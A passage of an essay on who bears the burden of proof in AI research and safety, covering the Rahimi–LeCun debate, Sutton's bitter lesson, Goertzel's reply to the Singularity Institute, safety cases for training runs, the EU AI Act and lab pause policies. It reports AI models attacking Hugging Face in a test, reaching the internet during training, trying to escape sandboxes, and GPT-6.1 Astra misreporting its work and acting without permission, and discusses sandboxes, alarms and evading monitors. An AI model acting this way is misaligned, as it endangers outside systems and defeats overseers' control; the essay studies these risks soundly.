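In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google made much the same complaint at a machine learning conference. In his speech accepting a test-of-time award for a paper with Ben Recht, he said that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made real discoveries but had little idea why their methods worked. According to Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Rahimi's two main charges were that researchers don't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and that they have no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another.

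Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied at once in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also said that theorists like simple problems and won't take on a complicated one until it matters in practice, and that Rahimi should work on the theory himself if he wasn't happy with the state of it.

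LeCun also thought that asking for theory first could do great harm. Training a neural network often produced a good solution in practice, but nothing guaranteed that it would. He wrote that researchers therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with better mathematics. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

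His history is a little one-sided, because theory sometimes comes first. Radio did come before information theory, as he said, but it came after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which predicted radio waves more than twenty years before anyone produced them on purpose. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by someone who teaches cryptography, makes another comparison, between cryptography before its modern theory and alchemy.

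Testing can meet the burden of proof much more easily for average accuracy than for security. If a network labels 95% of new photographs correctly, its makers have good evidence that it works on photographs like those, whether or not they understand it. But a cryptographic code may be unbroken only because nobody clever enough has tried to break it.

Rahimi also wanted the standard to depend on the stakes. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he wrote that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services but that AI had become too important for such careless methods. In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which matter, and run sanity tests on the results. Researchers can do both without a theory, so LeCun's history of the steam engine doesn't count against these proposals.

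Evidence for the first charge came later in 2018. It concerned batch normalization, a popular technique that rescales the values inside a network during training. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs statistically stable, an explanation that Rahimi had questioned in his speech. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made those inputs unstable again by adding noise. The networks still trained about as well, so although the technique was useful, the usual explanation for it was wrong.

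The second charge has also held up, because many published changes to the transformer fail when other teams retest them. Experimenters have become better at comparing designs fairly, as Rahimi asked, but they still have to run the comparison to find out which design works better.

LeCun's side needed evidence that theory would catch up with successful practice. There is now some, including rules for transferring the training step size to wider networks and the 2026 derivation of how loss falls with more text. These results don't yet let anyone choose an architecture on paper. But this progress isn't especially slow compared with LeCun's own example, the steam engine. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of such engines 55 years later, in 1824.

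### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a lesson from 70 years of AI research. He argued that general methods that can use more and more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, which encourages people to add more, but then progress levels off. In chess, for example, researchers had tried to capture how strong players understand the game, and were dismayed when a computer beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of moves.

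If Sutton is right, anyone who wants to build knowledge into a system should have to show that the knowledge will still help when computers are much faster. But his evidence was a handful of well-known examples, including Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He didn't count the cases in which built-in structure had worked better.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people had designed much of what made the successful systems work too. Convolutional networks, then the main kind for images, recognise a cat anywhere in a picture partly because their designers made them apply the same calculation everywhere. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure neural networks, had already made a similar point about AlphaZero. The program learned to play Go, chess and shogi without studying human games, but its designers had given it the rules and a method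 for searching ahead.

A fair test would compare systems with and without a piece of built-in structure as the data and computation grow. In 2020 a team at Google ran such a test on images, using a transformer that lacked most of the assumptions designed into convolutional networks. The transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, but better after training on about 300 million. This seemed to be a clear example of Sutton's lesson.

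Three years later, however, a team at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and the networks matched transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. Their built-in structure no longer gave them an advantage, but it hadn't made them perform worse. This supports Sutton's advice not to rely on such structure, but not his stronger claim that it eventually gets in the way.

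The evidence for language is also mixed. The Evolved Transformer's early lead disappeared as models grew. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers, which build in the assumption that a token's nearest neighbours matter, still helped in 2026 at 8 billion parameters. Defenders of built-in structure have therefore met their burden of proof for at least one small, very general assumption at the sizes Allen-Zhu tested, but not for detailed knowledge of grammar or the world.

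Many researchers cite Sutton's essay in support of ever larger language models, but Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that he doubted such models were the right starting point. He said they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Patel replied that imitation might give a system a good start before it learns from experience.

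LeCun, who defended neural networks against Rahimi, argues that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence. In 2022 he proposed an architecture with separate modules for perception, memory, predicting the world and choosing actions. He wants people to decide how the modules fit together, but the modules would be trained networks, so programmers wouldn't have to write down what they know.

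He is making two claims, with different burdens of proof. To show his architecture is better, he needs a system that beats a language model built with similar resources, preferably at tasks that involve planning in the physical world. Early versions have learned from video and have controlled robot arms, but none has shown anything like a language model's range of abilities. To show that language models can never reach human-level intelligence, he would have to rule out every way of extending them. Language models' successes don't refute this second claim unless he has said beforehand which ones would.

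Marcus wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In July 2025 he wrote that recent models had vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run code. Comparing the same model with and without a code interpreter would show how much the interpreter adds, but it wouldn't settle who was right. Marcus can call the interpreter a symbolic component, and Sutton's admirers can point out that the model learned to write the code through training.

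The same difficulty arises with GPT-6 Astra, which jumped to a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in a different harness. People designed the memory features that raised the score, so defenders of built-in structure can cite the result. But the features contain no knowledge of the games, and Sutton never objected to general methods. Unless both sides agree before a test on what counts as built-in, each can cite the same score as evidence for its own view.

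## Who must show that a system is safe before it is trained

A laboratory needs only one good training run to get a breakthrough, but to avoid harm it needs every run to go well. Suppose it trains 20 experimental models, and each has a 5% chance of being a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the laboratory can throw the other models away. If each training run also has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm is also about 64%, and throwing away the model afterwards doesn't undo it.

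Some harms happen during training or testing, so a safety check just before release would come too late to prevent them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 20 September, a model in training got limited access to the internet through a badly configured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

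### The Singularity Institute's requirement

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted the evidence before anyone built an AGI. Wilson, speaking in 2005 for himself and "to a lesser extent" for the Institute, said any design had to have predictable goals. He worried that goals would drift, and he thought that people who are confident something will work but have no technical argument for it are usually wrong.

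Wilson gave no figures for "usually wrong", but the record on performance fits his claim fairly well. Most of the supposed improvements to the transformer that Narang's team retested didn't help. There is no obvious reason to expect intuitions about safety to be better.

He separated the question of whether a system will stick to its goals from that of which goals it should have, and thought theorists could make progress on the first without settling the second. If reliable goals turned out to be impossible, he would accept going ahead with the best probabilistic methods, though perhaps only after people had found ways to enhance human intelligence. But he wanted researchers to try very hard first, and suspected many of dismissing the problem so they could get on with the "fun stuff". He didn't say how much failed effort would be enough, so a builder who disagreed with him couldn't tell when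 the requirement would no longer apply.

### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, although the only work he directed there was OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he attacked the belief that building AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had never found a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself:

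1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a system with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI reached a certain level, it would be fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. If its design wasn't provably friendly, the result would probably not respect people's right to exist.

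In the full post, Goertzel called the first step reasonably plausible but found the other three much less convincing. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have already changed a great deal and take many forms. He also expected AI to progress gradually towards a dangerous level.

If each of the four steps has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of 1 in 16, or about 6%. Goertzel did not give these figures and said he had no strong sense of the odds. He was right that showing something to be possible doesn't show it to be likely, and 6% is far from "highly likely", so he would be right on the question as he framed it. But hardly anyone would board an aeroplane with a 6% chance of crashing, and even an unlikely danger can be a good reason to ask for evidence first.

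Goertzel also doubted that anyone could meet the Institute's requirement, because a proof about a physical machine depends on laws of physics that scientists sometimes revise, and because "safety" is too vague to put into a theorem. He strongly suspected that any generally intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. His own GOLEM design was a possible route to provable safety, but it needed far too much computation to build. Wilson's distinction partly addresses the problem of vagueness, since people could study how to keep goals stable before agreeing on which goals they want, but they would still have to write the goals down before proving anything about a particular system.

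Goertzel wanted people to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, then study their ethics and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide together whether to build something superhuman, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch for dangerous technology. He wanted to postpone the burden of proof until there was evidence to debate, rather than reject it altogether.

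Events have partly supported Goertzel. For example, researchers discovered emergent misalignment through an experiment, not through theory. But learning from experiments is a good policy only while failed experiments do little harm. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, argued in October 2026 that this period had ended. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'*, he wrote that releasing systems and fixing the problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". He wants laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. Like Goertzel, he wants new science, so the two differ mainly over how badly an experiment can be allowed to go wrong.

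### A safety case for a model that doesn't exist

Engineers in dangerous industries often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument about whether a system is safe to deploy. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also apply the idea to training. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers start this work when development begins and continue until the system is retired.

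Before training there is no finished model to test, so the case has to be about the training run. A simplified one might look like this:

**Claim: this run will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory.**

- *The model can't reach outside systems.* The strongest existing models have tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it will run.
- *If it does get out, staff will stop it quickly.* The alarms have caught staged escapes and replays of past incidents.
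- *It is unlikely to try.* Smaller models trained in the same way behaved well, and reviewers have checked the training tasks for rewards that encourage cheating.
- *It won't be much more capable than the other three parts assume.* Forecasts from smaller runs support this, and the developer will test the model at fixed points during training.

The sandbox and the alarms exist before the model does, so staff can test them directly. Evidence about the model has to come from smaller versions, earlier snapshots, predecessors or forecasts. A developer can rely less on forecasts by approving the training run only as far as the next test, then using the results to write a new safety case.

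The safeguards in a safety case may also fail together. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of trying to escape, an attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the sandbox, and the alarms miss 10% of escapes. If the failures are independent, the risk of an undetected escape is 1 in 10,000. But if every model capable of getting past the sandbox can also evade the alarms, the risk is 1 in 1,000. A developer can't determine which figure is right by testing each safeguard on its own.

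Long points out that the engineer must first draw a boundary around the system. Some risks go unaddressed if the boundary is too small, while the engineer has to answer for things outside anyone's control if it is too large. The boundary is hard to draw for an agent that can use tools, because what it can affect depends partly on weaknesses in other people's computers.

### What OpenAI proposed

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". "Emergent" seems to include surprise here, since a safety case could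 cover behaviour that people had foreseen.

Reinforcement learning comes after the main training run, so a network already exists when someone writes one of these cases. The writer can test it, but still has to predict how further training will change it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the measures:

- People and AI agents review the training data, and the scoring penalises models that try to exploit their tests.
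- The automated graders don't see a model's written reasoning, so training doesn't reward it for making that reasoning look good.
- Developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks the run.
- Snapshots of the model from frontier runs attack the sandbox so that staff can find and close the gaps.
- Records of what agents do go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

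According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Both rules make stopping the default when reviewers disagree or nobody responds to an alert.

OpenAI had already been gathering evidence of this kind. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it did smaller-scale training to assess the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) said that safety cases were in use, that models needed a safety review before each new stage, and that frontier training should have no live internet access.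 IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the September guidelines but didn't think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that a list of known risks would leave out the ones nobody has thought of. He also wanted an attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This would give developers much more evidence, because blocked attempts should be far more common than successful ones.

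### Who judges the case

In Wigmore's example, A had to convince M, whose own money was at stake. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company writes the safety case and its own managers decide whether it is good enough. People outside the company could be harmed, but they have no vote in that decision. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* raises a related worry that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for reasons to believe it is.

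In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will test specific claims, including that training didn't reward models for working against their developers. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

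Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics said the terms were much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Even with more access, the assessors would supply evidence, and OpenAI would still decide whether to train.

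### A legal burden triggered by arithmetic

The European Union's AI Act places a burden on developers based on how much computation they use. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with a total of more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Developers count these same arithmetic operations when they plan a training run.

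Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer can work out in advance that a model with 100 billion parameters will cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Training Chinchilla took about 6% of the threshold amount.

The provider, usually the company that develops the model, must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. Companies reserve computing power well ahead, so a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The provider doesn't need permission or a reply from the Commission to continue.

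The provider can submit arguments against the classification with its notification, but it has to show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that doesn't present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model counts as one with systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The classification therefore stands if the evidence is inconclusive. A provider who has finished training could support a rebuttal with tests on which the model performed poorly. Before training, it would have to use forecasts, which are good for loss but much less reliable for particular abilities.

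Computation is a crude measure of danger. Better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and a model below the threshold could still be dangerous, though the Commission can designate such models itself. The heavier duties mostly concern models that people can already use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the Act, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

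A company can instead tie its duties to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Capability is closer to what matters, but someone has to find out that the model has reached that level. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, but a version of the model already existed by then.

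InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set limit based on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so a loss of 1.92 gives a perplexity of about 6.8. A developer with a good scaling law could predict before training whether a model will cross the limit. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity also reflects improvements in method. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, which now account for much of what models can do. OpenAI calculated its published figures on private code, so outsiders can't check them.

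### Pausing a run and shelving a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 committed the company to pause training if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace.

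The new policy changed the default. Training used to stop if safeguards were inadequate, but now that also depends on how far ahead Anthropic's rivals are. Their progress doesn't affect whether a particular run is safe, but it may affect the danger to the world as a whole, which is what Anthropic's argument is about. The company can still choose to wait. According to InfoCom, it later delayed the main training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident.

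In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after training it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, that compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without permission, she said, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

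In this case, OpenAI didn't release the model because the tests went badly, which is how the burden of proof should work for a release. But the tests couldn't protect anyone from what the model might have done during training, which OpenAI had already paid for. The company hopes to train later models from the same base.

The result also shows that a safety case written before training can be wrong even when it draws on evidence from a closely related model. GPT-6 Astra was an obvious source of evidence about how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave, but a developer who assumed that the new model would be at least as honest as the old one would have been wrong.

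### Can anyone prove that a danger is absent?

Developers can reasonably object that nobody can prove a model will never do harm. If n independent tests produce no failures, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real use, and the model must not behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

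A safety case, however, has to show only that the risk is acceptable under stated conditions, not that harm is impossible. Part of the argument can rest on safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, a million training tasks would include about 15,000 attempts, and a sandbox that stopped 99.9% of them would let about 15 through. The true rate in training may be much lower if the tests were designed to tempt the model. Either way, the developer can try to lower the measured rate and can use it to estimate how strong the sandbox needs to be.

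Simple restrictions can give firmer assurance, because a model with no internet connection can't attack anything on the internet. But this holds only if the connection is actually absent. On 20 September, OpenAI meant to keep its model off the internet and failed.

### What waiting costs

Gathering evidence that a system is safe takes time and money. OpenAI estimated in its August post that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computation it monitored, and said that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays". Goertzel objected that avoiding the development of advanced AGI because of speculative fears would itself kill people, since he expected AGI to cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies.

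About 60 million people die each year. If a safe AGI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a delay that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. On these assumptions, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. That threshold would be much lower if future generations were counted, and it would also be lower if the AGI were less useful.

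The comparison therefore depends on how much a year of waiting would improve safety. Goertzel thought that theory without experiments would achieve little. If he was right, an open-ended wait for a proof is hard to justify. A pause to repair a known hole in a sandbox is much easier to justify, because the work is specific and people can check when it is finished.

Goertzel also thought that nobody would stop the race voluntarily, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing its pledge. A rule that binds every developer would remove much of this difficulty, because careful developers would no longer fall behind. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. The company's December proposal for common standards has the same aim, but InfoCom reports that it leaves open who would enforce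 the limits and what role governments would have.
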